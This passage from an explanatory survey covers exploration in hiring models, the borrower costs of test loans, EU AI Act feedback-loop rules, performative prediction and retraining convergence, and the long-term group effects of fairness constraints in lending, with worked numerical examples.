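All of these tests use datasets in which the researchers know everyone's outcome and hide some. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) instead uses the records of a large American company, where many outcomes really are missing. The company received 88,666 applications for professional jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and the company hired about 10% of those interviewed. Nobody knows whether it would have hired the people it didn't interview.

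The researchers trained a model on the 2016 and 2017 interviews to predict who would be hired, then ran two versions of it on later applications. The updated model retrained after every 100 applicants and selected the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model retrained in the same way but added an uncertainty bonus to each applicant's predicted chance, which was larger for applicants unlike those already in its data. For example, it would rank someone with a predicted chance of 8% and a bonus of 12 points above someone with a predicted chance of 12% and a bonus of 4 points. The exploring model uses no lottery, so two people with identical applications in the same round get the same score.

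Both versions of *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman) use the all-data rule. The 2021 draft also tested a static model, which was never retrained. The figures differ slightly between the two versions, so comparisons should stay within one version.

| Screening method | Black and Hispanic share of interviews, draft | Interviews leading to a hire, draft | Black and Hispanic share of interviews, published | Interviews leading to a hire, published |
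|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Static model | 2% | 24% | – | – |
| Updated model | 5% | 35% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24% | 33% | 24.3% | 27% |

In the draft, adding new data improved the static model on both measures, but the updated model still gave Black and Hispanic applicants half as many interviews as the recruiters did. Exploration raised their share far more. Based on the published figures, for every 1,000 interviews, replacing the updated model with the exploring one would mean 50 fewer hires and about 200 more interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants. Both models would produce far more hires than the recruiters.

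A quota was much less successful. When Li and colleagues made the updated model match the racial mix of the applicants, only about 10% of its selections led to a hire. They attribute this to the model having to choose a set number from each group within a short period, however strong that period's applicants were.

The shares of interviews are exact because they come from counting the people each model selected. The models' hiring rates are estimates, because Li and colleagues had to infer outcomes for people the company never interviewed from the outcomes of similar people it did. Each model could also learn only from people that both it and the recruiters had selected. In a live trial, an exploring model could learn from the outcome of everyone it selected.

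For a second comparison, Li and colleagues used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were more lenient than others. This let them study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient.

| Borderline applicants | Hired | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| High score from the updated model | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Low score from the updated model | 5.6% | 13.9% |
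| High score from the exploring model | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Low score from the exploring model | 6.3% | 6.9% |

The difference between 4.5% and 13.9% is large compared with its standard error, but the other differences are not. So there is good evidence that relying more on the updated model would reduce the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The benefits of relying more on the exploring model are less certain for these applicants.

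The study gives little direct evidence that exploration led to better learning, since neither model clearly improved over the 16-month test. The exploring model learned faster only in simulations where the researchers gradually raised one group's hiring rate. It soon selected more people from that group, while the updated model took much longer because it had rarely selected them before. When the researchers instead lowered a minority group's hiring rate, the exploring model selected far fewer of its members, so its preference for unfamiliar applicants does not permanently protect any group.

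### Who bears the cost of a test

Exploration can harm the people it turns down. The logistic policy randomly refuses some promising applicants. These refusals are avoidable, because the semi-logistic policy and Yang and colleagues' method accept everyone above the cut-off.

When the number of places is fixed, however, testing one applicant displaces another, even without a lottery. Asian people made up 58% of the later applicants in Li and colleagues' study and 57% of those recruiters interviewed, but only 43% of those the exploring model selected. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Asian share rose to 63%, the white share fell from 33% to 23%, and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%. Neither version had a diversity target, and the choice of features alone changed who got interviews.

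Risky loans may also be distributed unevenly across groups. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places no fairness constraint on exploration, so it may give one group more opportunities than another. Keswani and colleagues' adjustment would send more test loans to groups that earlier policies had mostly excluded, which would increase those groups' access to credit but also their share of the defaults.

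How much this matters depends on what a default does to the borrower. The utility in these experiments includes the lender's loss but not debt collection, legal costs or damage to the borrower's credit record. Rateike and colleagues cite a warning by Wachter and others that a loan someone can't repay may worsen inequality.

Suppose a borrower who repays a loan gains 0.3 and one who defaults loses 0.5. Someone with a 65% chance of repaying then gains 0.02 on average, while someone with a 40% chance loses 0.18. So a test loan just below the lender's 70% break-even point can be good for the borrower, but one far below it is usually harmful. This is a reason to make test loans only near the cut-off, although people further down then never get a chance to show that the lender is wrong about them. A lender could also make test loans smaller or write off the debt when one fails, but repayment of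 such loans may not predict repayment of ordinary ones well.

The harm is different in other fields. An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours of a candidate's time. If a court releases a defendant as a test and the defendant commits a crime, the victim suffers much of the harm.

The main reply to these objections is that a policy without exploration also harms people, specifically those whom earlier policies excluded, and the harm can continue indefinitely. If a score band has 100 applicants per batch and 75 of them would repay, a lender that always refuses the band turns away 75 creditworthy people each time, and none of them appears in its records as a mistake.

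By the earlier calculation, the lender needs about 300 loans to get a reasonable estimate of this band's profit, and about 75 of those borrowers will default. If it accepts half of the applicants, it needs six batches and refuses about 225 creditworthy people. If it accepts 5%, it needs 60 batches and refuses about 4,275.

This argument depends on the lender keeping its records. Under the latest-batch rule, a lender that accepts 5% of the band discards the results of five test loans after each retraining and asks five more people to take the same risk. Unless the population is changing quickly, the lender exposes borrowers to the risk of testing without getting much of the benefit.

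The reply is weaker if the excluded applicants really are bad risks. If 60% of the band repays, 300 test loans produce about 120 defaults and only confirm that the lender was right to refuse. The lender can't know this in advance. Even when a test succeeds, the borrowers who default during it are usually not the people who benefit from the better policy later. Exploration is therefore easiest to defend when the lender has reason to doubt its predictions and when a default does the borrower little harm.

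### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must design these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applications.

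These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

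Article 15(4) doesn't require exploration or specify which batches a developer should train on. A lender might try to comply by making random test loans, putting bounds on missing outcomes or regularly checking on the people it refuses. The wording most clearly covers a model that updates itself while in use. A lender that fits a new model every quarter and releases it as a separate version creates the same kind of loop, but it is less clear that such a model "continues to learn" under the Act.

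## When people respond to the policy: does retraining settle down?

The methods for filling in missing outcomes treat the population as fixed. If applicants react to the policy, each new policy changes the data used to train the next one, and the lender may never stop retraining. To separate this problem from selective labels, we assume for now that the lender sees everyone's outcome. Both problems occur together when the lender retrains only on accepted cases and people also respond to the policy.

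*Performative Prediction* sets out the standard theory. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, lenders charge higher interest rates to borrowers they predict are likely to default, and the higher rates make default more likely.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model and P_θ for the distribution of the data that people produce while the lender uses that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a record z. Repeated risk minimization refits the model on the data that the last model produced:

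θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from P_θₜ

This is the iterative sequence with a full refit each time and batches so large that they contain no sampling noise.

A model θ_S is performatively stable if a refit on its own data returns the same model:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from P_θₛ

A model θ_O is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce:

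θ_O = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from P_θ

The definitions differ only in the source of the data. For stability, the lender compares all models on the same data, whereas for optimality, the data change with each model.

A lender can check stability by retraining once. Checking optimality is much harder because the lender needs to know how people would respond to every other model, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out.

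### The condition for convergence

Whether repeated risk minimization reaches a stable model depends on three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the population. If two models differ by 1 in their parameters, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the records to turn one distribution into the other.
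- β is the smoothness of the loss. Moving a record by 1 changes the slope of the loss by at most β.
- γ is the curvature of the loss. Moving the parameters by 1 changes the slope by at least γ, so the loss has a single, clear minimum.

Suppose two models differ by 1. The data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss on those data differ by at most εβ. A difference of εβ in slope moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. The two refitted models are therefore at most εβ/γ apart. If this ratio is below 1, each retraining brings the lender closer to a unique stable model:

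distance after t retrainings ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × starting distance

With a ratio of 0.5, ten retrainings remove at least 99.9% of the starting distance.

*Performative Prediction* also proves that retraining can fail to settle down if any of the assumptions is missing. For example, a loss with no curvature can make the model jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people respond.

In another of its examples, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. Everyone's outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower. Traffic can behave a little like this, since drivers may fill a road that an app predicts to be clear. No stable model exists, but the optimal prediction is ½. Latest-batch retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and every prediction is as wrong as possible. The all-data rule does much better. Starting from 0, it predicts 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43,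 and gets ever closer to ½.

The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining may also converge without it. *Performative Prediction* simulated a lender with data on 18,357 people, who could change three features: use of existing credit lines, number of credit lines and number of real estate loans. Each person shifted these features against the model's weights by an amount proportional to ε, which did not change their likelihood of default. The paper's constants imply that the condition holds only when ε is below about 0.03. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. A version that took one gradient step per round also converged for small values, although none of the values tested met the stricter condition for that method.

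### One example under both rules

The theory above covers only the latest-batch rule. A small invented example shows how the all-data rule differs. The model is a single number θ, its prediction of the average outcome, and the average outcome is

1 + εθ

Here ε can be positive or negative. If it is positive, predictions are partly self-fulfilling, as with the bank that charges more for high predicted risk. If it is negative, they are partly self-defeating. For example, a school that predicts a high drop-out rate may lower it by spending more on helping its students.

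With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition for the latest-batch rule is that ε lies between −1 and 1. Each refit predicts the mean of its training data. Starting from θ₀ = 0 with large batches of equal size, the two rules give these predictions:

| Retrainings | Latest batch, ε = −1.5 | All data, ε = −1.5 | Latest batch, ε = 0.5 | All data, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
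| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.375 | 1.75 | 1.375 |
| 4 | −1.625 | 0.391 | 1.875 | 1.453 |
| 10 | −22.7 | 0.399 | 1.998 | 1.648 |
| Stable value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

The stable value solves θ = 1 + εθ, which gives 1/(1 − ε). Let eₜ be the distance of θₜ from it. Under the latest-batch rule, θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ, and subtracting the stable value from both sides gives

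eₜ₊₁ = ε · eₜ

The error therefore halves at each retraining when ε = 0.5. When ε = −1.5, it changes sign and grows by half each time.

Under the all-data rule, the pooled data consist of t old batches, whose mean is the current prediction θₜ, and one new batch with mean 1 + εθₜ. The next prediction is

θₜ₊₁ = [t · θₜ + (1 + εθₜ)] / (t + 1)

and the error is

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ · (t + ε)/(t + 1) = eₜ · [1 − (1 − ε)/(t + 1)]

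Multiplying these factors shows that, for large t, the error shrinks in proportion to t^−(1−ε). This is t^−2.5 for ε = −1.5 and t^−0.5 for ε = 0.5.

The all-data rule therefore converges whenever ε is below 1, no matter how strongly outcomes move against the prediction. But it can be extremely slow when predictions are self-fulfilling. With ε = 0.5, it takes about 334,000 retrainings to get as close to the stable value as the latest-batch rule gets in ten. It is slow because the early batches, which come from predictions that were much too low, stay in the average.

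Neither rule settles if ε is above 1. With ε = 1.5, the distance from the stable value grows by half at each retraining under the latest-batch rule. Under the all-data rule, it grows roughly in proportion to the square root of t.

Training on a sliding window of the last W batches lies between training on the latest batch and training on all accumulated data. In this example, retraining with such a window settles whenever ε is between −W and 1, so two batches are enough for ε = −1.5. With ε = 0.5, a window of two batches eventually removes about 36% of the error per retraining, compared with 50% for the latest batch alone.

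### Pooling as a brake

The latest-batch rule fails at ε = −1.5 because each retraining overcorrects. A high prediction produces low outcomes, so the next prediction is too low, which produces outcomes that are too high by an even larger amount. Including old batches helps by limiting how far the model moves at each retraining, but a lender can limit that movement without them.

With ε = −1.5, the lender that moves its estimate only halfway towards the newest batch predicts 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, and its error shrinks by three quarters each time. With ε = 0.5, the error shrinks by a quarter each time, which is slower than with full retraining but much faster than with pooling everything. A warm start with limited training can therefore stabilise a lender that uses only its latest batch.

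Slow adaptation by people can have the same effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe models in which only part of the population responds to each new deployment. If half the people in the example respond each time and the average outcome also starts at 0, full retraining on the latest batch gives the same sequence as the halfway update.

Sampling noise gives another reason to move slowly. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that latest-batch retraining never fully settles if the batch size stays constant, even when the average outcome responds only mildly. In the example, the variance of the prediction eventually stays at

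σ² / [N(1 − ε²)]

where σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes and N is the number of people in each batch. With σ = 1, N = 100 and ε = 0.5, the prediction keeps moving around the stable value with a standard deviation of 0.115. The all-data rule takes about 100 retrainings to get equally close, but its error then keeps shrinking.

Kabra and Patel suggest either collecting ever larger batches or adding a penalty for moving away from the previous model. If the penalty grows in proportion to t, retraining on constant-sized batches does converge. For this example, that remedy turns out to be the all-data rule under another name. Minimising

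½(θ − batch mean)² + (t/2)(θ − θₜ)²

gives (batch mean + t · θₜ)/(t + 1), which is the pooled average. A lender that can no longer store old records could therefore reproduce the all-data rule exactly here. More complex models have no such exact equivalence.

### What researchers have proved about mixing batches

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* compares latest-batch retraining with methods that mix data from several past models. It proves that, for latest-batch retraining, the factor εβ/γ is the best possible without further assumptions. The proof uses the example above without the constant 1, so the mean of the data is proportional to θ. In that problem, each retraining multiplies the error by exactly εβ/γ.

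The paper then considers every method that trains on a weighted mix of past batches, with weights that add up to 1. These methods include both retraining rules and every sliding window. Mixing over a fixed window doesn't change which models are stable, because once the model stops changing, all the batches in the window come from the same distribution.

To show a benefit from mixing, the researchers measure sensitivity by changes in the model's predictions rather than its parameters. The ratio that matters is then √ε · M/γ, where M is the steepest slope the loss can have. This ε is not directly comparable to the earlier one. Latest-batch retraining is certain to settle if the ratio is below 1. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about sensitivity, averaging the last two batches raises the limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155. The paper's formula gives these limits for longer windows:

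| Batches averaged | Certain to settle if the ratio is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.083 |
| 4 | 1.033 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| Very many | 0.87 |

The guarantee weakens as the window grows beyond two batches, and from five batches onwards it is no better than the guarantee for training on the latest batch alone. This probably reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of long windows. In the one-number example, every extra batch widens the range of ε for which retraining settles. General bounds of this kind use only the size of the response, so they must also hold for self-fulfilling feedback, which pooling doesn't fix.

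A higher limit doesn't imply faster convergence either, as the paper acknowledges. With a ratio of 0.5, the guaranteed error bound halves at each retraining on the latest batch, but shrinks by only about a third when retraining uses two batches.

The paper also limits what any mix could achieve. Returning to the first measure of sensitivity, it constructs a problem on which no choice of weights can make the error shrink faster than

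(εβ / 2γ)ᵗ

With εβ/γ = 0.5, the latest-batch rule reduces the error to a thousandth of its initial value in ten retrainings. On the paper's hard problem, even the best mix needs about five retrainings to achieve the same reduction.

The hard problem has a long chain of parameters. An outside push affects only the data for the first parameter, and the data for each later parameter depend on that parameter and the one before it. The starting model has a non-zero value only for the first parameter. Each deployment passes the push one step along the chain, so after a few retrainings no batch contains information about the parameters the push hasn't reached. Those parameters are still at zero however the batches are weighted, although their stable values are non-zero.

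The one-number example has no chain to discover, so a suitable mix of the first two batches can reach the stable value at the second retraining. With ε = 0.5, the first two batches have means of 1 and 1.5, and weights of −1 and 2 give the stable value, −1 + 3 = 2. With ε = −1.5, the means are 1 and −0.5, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the stable value, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

This is consistent with the lower bound, which proves only that at least one hard problem exists. The all-data rule's success at ε = −1.5 is also consistent with it, because the hard problem assumes a ratio of at most 1 and the ratio here is 1.5. At ε = −1.5 the all-data rule does beat the bound for latest-batch retraining, but that bound applies only to methods that discard old batches.

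### Credit and ride-hailing simulations

The same researchers tested windows of different lengths on a public credit dataset with 11 features per person. Each rejected person replaced some of their features with those of a randomly chosen applicant. The chance of rejection was the model's predicted risk of default plus 0.55, so more than half of the applicants changed their features in every round. The researchers retrained a neural network 50 times and averaged the results over 500 runs.

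The experiments measured how much a model's loss changed once people responded to it. Averaging two batches instead of one cut this change almost in half, especially in the early rounds, and some of the benefit remained after 50 retrainings. Longer windows reduced the change further, but each increase helped less, and using half the history worked about as well as using all of it. All the methods ended with almost the same loss. With longer windows, the loss fluctuated less but was sometimes higher along the way.

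*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* reports a similar pattern in a simulated market where two ride-hailing firms set prices at 11 locations in Boston. Old data made matters worse at first because the starting prices were random, but over 40 retrainings, longer windows mostly led to smaller changes in loss.

These results show that pooling can make a retraining loop more stable, but the measure can make a model look closer to stability than it is. A model that changes slowly causes small changes in people's behaviour. In the one-number example with ε = 0.5, the all-data prediction moves less than the latest-batch prediction at each of the four retrainings after the first, but it is further from the stable value throughout.

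The credit simulation also favours old data because it involves only covariate shift, under which old records remain accurate. Old records can be misleading if applicants game the score without becoming safer borrowers, as in the simulation in *Performative Prediction*.

Evidence from real deployments is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that deployed a range of models and recorded how a real population responded to each. Most experiments instead add an invented response to an existing dataset. Researchers can retrain as often as they like in these simulations, but a bank's applicants may take years to adapt to a single model.

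### What retraining comes to favour

Even when retraining settles, its predictions partly reflect the model's own influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, separates this influence from the rest of the outcome. For a person or item with features x, the average outcome is

s(x) + ε · f(x)

where f(x) is the model's prediction and s(x) is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, s(x) might represent the quality of a video, while ε reflects the extra viewing time a video gets because the site expected people to watch it.

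Latest-batch retraining with squared error then behaves like the one-number example for each x separately, with s(x) in place of 1. If ε is between −1 and 1, the prediction settles at

s(x) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.5, every prediction is twice the stable signal, so the predictions are inflated but still rank the videos correctly.

If feedback is too strong for ordinary retraining to settle, a penalty on large predictions can stabilize it. A penalty of strength δ changes the stable prediction to s(x)/(1 + δ − ε), and retraining converges as long as the size of ε is below 1 + δ. With ε = 1.5 and δ = 1, the error shrinks by a quarter with each retraining and the prediction settles at 2s(x). Without the penalty, the predictions would grow without limit.

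If only the ranking matters, a site can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the ranking then moves towards the stable signal under positive feedback of any strength, unless it starts exactly opposite to that signal. This may take many retrainings. If 90% of the response comes from the model and 10% from quality, the bound on the mismatch shrinks by a tenth per retraining, so cutting it to a tenth of its initial value takes about 22 retrainings.

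A lender in this setting could also calculate the stable predictions without waiting for retraining to settle. In the example with ε = −1.5, the first three models are 0, 1 and −0.5. The lender can infer ε from these, because the second change is −1.5 times the first, and the stable value is then 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. Three models are enough even though the sequence diverges. This calculation could be badly wrong if batches are small or the response changes over time.

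Hardt proves that the rate in the one-number example also holds for language models trained on pooled data. If each round adds fixed amounts of real and model-generated text to a growing pool, the error shrinks as t^−p, where p is the real text's share of the new text. When half the new text is real, the error shrinks as t^−0.5, the same slow rate as for ε = 0.5.

Hardt's results require every kind of case to keep appearing in the data with its outcome. A lender with a fixed cut-off doesn't meet this requirement, so retraining may never find the stable signal among rejected applicants. The signal can also be unjust. If past discrimination lowered a group's income and therefore its ability to repay, that effect is part of s(x), and retraining preserves it.

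### Stable models that are not optimal

A stable model can be worse than one the lender would never reach by retraining. *Performative Prediction* proves that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a record's data change. Stable and optimal models are therefore close when people respond weakly, but can be far apart when people respond strongly.

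Kabra and Patel show how the kind of response determines whether the stable prediction is optimal. It is optimal if the model shifts only the average outcome, as in the one-number example, but not if the model also affects how much outcomes vary. Suppose ε = 0.5 and the standard deviation of outcomes is 1 + 0.25θ. Both retraining rules still lead to a prediction of 2, with a loss of 1.125. Predicting 0.8 underestimates the average outcome but makes outcomes less variable, which reduces the loss to 0.9. The stable prediction's loss is therefore 25% higher than necessary. A penalty of 0.75 · θ²/2 would make retraining settle at 0.8, but the lender can choose the right penalty only if it knows how its predictions affect the variation.

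Lower loss is not always better for the people a model makes predictions about. *Performative Prediction* compares stable and optimal models using a biased coin whose odds depend on a known feature and partly on the prediction. The same formulas can describe a hypothetical lender with two kinds of applicant. Without the model's influence, 70% of one kind and 30% of the other would repay, but the predictions are partly self-fulfilling.

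| Model | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of applicant. Its predictions are wrong, but they push people towards more predictable outcomes, which lowers the loss. It also leaves the worse-off applicants with a lower repayment rate than either the stable model or no model. A lender that aimed for performative optimality would need to decide whether it wanted to steer people this way.

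### Stable models that are not fair

Stability also doesn't limit differences between groups. Hardt allows the strength of feedback to vary with a person's features, and the stable prediction is then s(x)/(1 − ε(x)). Hardt doesn't apply this to groups, but under this formula a model can treat two groups alike at first and very differently later.

A hypothetical lender serves two groups of borrowers, A and B. It gives everyone a small loan, with an interest rate that rises with their predicted risk of default, and offers a larger loan to anyone whose predicted risk is at most 30%. In both groups, 20% of borrowers would default regardless of the prediction. Higher interest causes further defaults, especially in group B, whose members have less saved. The feedback strength is 0.2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The lender fits its predictions separately for each group and starts with a predicted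 risk of 20% for both.

| Retrainings | Group A, latest batch | Group B, latest batch | Group A, all data | Group B, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| 2 | 24.8% | 35% | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 40% | 24.8% | 36.5% |
| Stable value | 25% | 40% | 25% | 40% |

The first model offers larger loans to everyone and satisfies both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. From the second retraining on, everyone in group A still qualifies but nobody in group B does, although at least 60% of group B repay. Training on all accumulated data slows this change but doesn't prevent it.

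An accuracy check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the stable predictions match the actual default rates in both groups. Checking the first model's training data wouldn't reveal it either, because the difference appears only after people respond. The lender could do more by changing the decision than by changing its training data. If a cap on interest rates halved the feedback in group B, the stable risk would be 26.7%, and the whole group would qualify again.

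People can also respond by leaving. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a set-up from Jin and others in which a model changes the proportions of two groups among its users but not the members' characteristics. In an invented example, a model predicts one number for everyone. The right answer is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and members of a group leave if the prediction is wrong by more than 0.5.

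If group B starts as 30% of users, the first model predicts 0.3. Group B leaves, and the next model trained on the latest batch predicts 0. This model is stable and optimal, because it makes no errors on the users who remain. If group B had started as 70% of users, retraining would have settled at 1 and driven out group A instead. The all-data rule reaches the same result more slowly. Its prediction falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and then to 0.1, and is never high enough to bring group B back.

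## What repeated decisions do to groups over time

People who leave a service stop supplying data, but decisions also change the people who stay. A borrower who repays builds a better credit record, while one who defaults may struggle to borrow for years. Lending too freely to a group can therefore leave the group worse off, even under a fairness rule meant to help it.

### How loans change a group's average score

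Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analysed one round of lending to two groups with different credit scores. A borrower with score x repays with probability p(x). In their experiments, repayment raises the score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

Δ(x) = 75 · p(x) − 150 · (1 − p(x)) = 225 · p(x) − 150

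This is positive if the borrower has more than a two-in-three chance of repaying. Refused applicants keep their scores. If P(x) is the share of a group with score x, and π(x) is the propensity, the group's mean score changes by

Δμ = Σ P(x) · π(x) · Δ(x)

The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. Liu and colleagues call a decline "active harm". They use "relative harm" for a result worse than the group would get from a lender interested only in profit.

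If a lender starts with the highest-scoring applicants and works down, the first borrowers are likely to repay, so the group's mean score rises. It peaks when the next borrower has a two-in-three chance of repaying. Each further loan lowers the mean, which eventually falls below its starting point. Liu and colleagues call the graph of the change in mean score against the acceptance rate the outcome curve.

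They assume that any loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. This is plausible because a lender loses the whole sum in a default but earns only interest on a repaid loan. Under this assumption, a lender that maximises profit never causes a decline. The lender in the earlier examples satisfies the assumption because it breaks even at 70%, just above two thirds.

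### Equal acceptance rates that lower scores

In an invented example, this lender sorts applicants into three bands. Group A is the disadvantaged group.

| Score band | Repayment rate | Average score change per loan | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | +52.5 | 20% | 60% |
| Middle | 75% | +18.75 | 20% | 20% |
| Low | 40% | −60 | 60% | 20% |

With no fairness rule, the lender accepts the top two bands, which contain 40% of group A and 80% of group B. Group A's mean score rises by 14.25 points and group B's by 35.25.

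The lender can satisfy demographic parity by refusing profitable applicants in group B or accepting unprofitable ones in group A. The cheaper choice depends on the size of the groups.

| Group A's share of applicants | Acceptance rate in both groups | Change in group A's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | +14.25 |
| 20% | 60% | +2.25 |
| 10% | 80% | −9.75 |

When group A makes up 10% of applicants, the lender can accept nine more people from group B for every extra person from group A. Nine middle-band loans earn 0.45, which more than covers the expected loss of 0.3 on one low-band loan. The lender therefore raises group A's acceptance rate to 80%, and most of the extra borrowers will default. When the groups are the same size, the lender achieves parity by refusing half of the people in group B whom it would otherwise accept, which does not benefit group A.

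Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity causes active harm to the disadvantaged group if that group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its mean score.

Equality of opportunity can also lead to too much lending. In the 10% case above, it makes the lender accept about 85% of group A, whose mean score then falls by 12.9 points. In other cases it does less harm than demographic parity, and Liu and colleagues conclude that no general rule can rank the two. Equality of opportunity reduces lending to the disadvantaged group if a profit-seeking lender already accepts a larger share of creditworthy people in that group than in the other.

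Their argument counts against fairness rules only if the lender's estimates are accurate. If the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends the group too little, and a rule that raises the group's acceptance rate is more likely to help. A lender that has refused most of a group for years may well be underestimating its scores.

### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, prepared by Hardt and colleagues. Liu's team compared black borrowers (18% of the modelled population) with white borrowers (82%) and let the repayment curve differ by group. Default meant falling at least 90 days behind on some debt within the next 18 to 24 months.

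The result depended on how much the lender lost on a default. When a default cost four times the profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of black borrowers, while equality of opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three policies lowered it.

The difference comes from the repayment chance at which the lender breaks even. This is 80% in the first case and about 91% in the second, while borrowers gain on average once their chance of repaying is above about 67%. The more cautious lender refuses many people whom a loan would help, so a fairness rule can raise lending further before it starts to do harm.

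The scores and repayment rates are real, but the score changes of +75 and −150 are assumptions. With a smaller penalty for default, the harm would begin at a higher acceptance rate or disappear. A credit score is also only one measure of a borrower's welfare.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could directly aim to raise the disadvantaged group's mean score as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. The lender would need to know how loans affect scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes learning this from data on people's finances after an existing model has made decisions about them. The lender has to follow people for long enough to see the effect.

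### From one step to many

In *Fairness is not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues extended the lending model to many steps. In their simulation, borrowers can apply again with their new scores, so each decision changes the population the lender faces later. They compared a lender that maximises profit with one that must also satisfy equality of opportunity at every step.

Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that the fairness rule sometimes lowered the cut-off for the disadvantaged group. The gap in credit scores between the groups then grew wider than under the profit-maximising lender, as the one-step model would suggest, but the disadvantaged group also received many more loans in total. Whether the rule helped or hurt the group depends on whether its members benefit more from getting loans or from having good scores.

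The simulation also showed that equality of opportunity at every step doesn't guarantee equality of opportunity overall. The following table gives an invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants, year 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Accepted in year 1 | 150 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| Creditworthy applicants, year 2 | 100 | 300 |
| Accepted in year 2 | 90 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
| Accepted over both years | 60% | 80% |

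The lender treated the groups equally each year, but most of group A's creditworthy members applied when the lender was strict. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data changes or disappears when the parts are combined.

The paradox matters for a lender that trains with a fairness penalty on pooled data. In the example, such a lender would find a gap of 20 percentage points, although its current policy has no gap, and might start favouring applicants outside group B. With other numbers, an opposite gap in an old batch could cancel out a large gap in the latest one. A lender that wants its next policy to be fair should therefore measure the gap among current applicants, even if it uses old loans to estimate their chances of repaying.

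### When a group disappears from the data

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognition, where people stop using a model that often gets things wrong. Each round, they retrained the model on that round's users alone, which is the latest-batch rule. The size of each group follows

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

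If the share of a group's users who leave each round equals the model's error rate for that group, the group's size settles at the number of newcomers per round divided by the error rate. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group settles at 100,000 users if the error rate is 1%, but only 2,000 if it is 50%.

In the main simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and gained 1,000 more each round. One classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. The model was highly accurate for both groups at first. Chance differences then left one group slightly smaller, so its errors counted slightly less when the next model was trained. More of its members left, which reduced its weight again. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 the group had almost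 vanished from the data.

Neither group was a minority at the start, so which one would lose depended only on chance. Checking the first model would not have revealed a problem.

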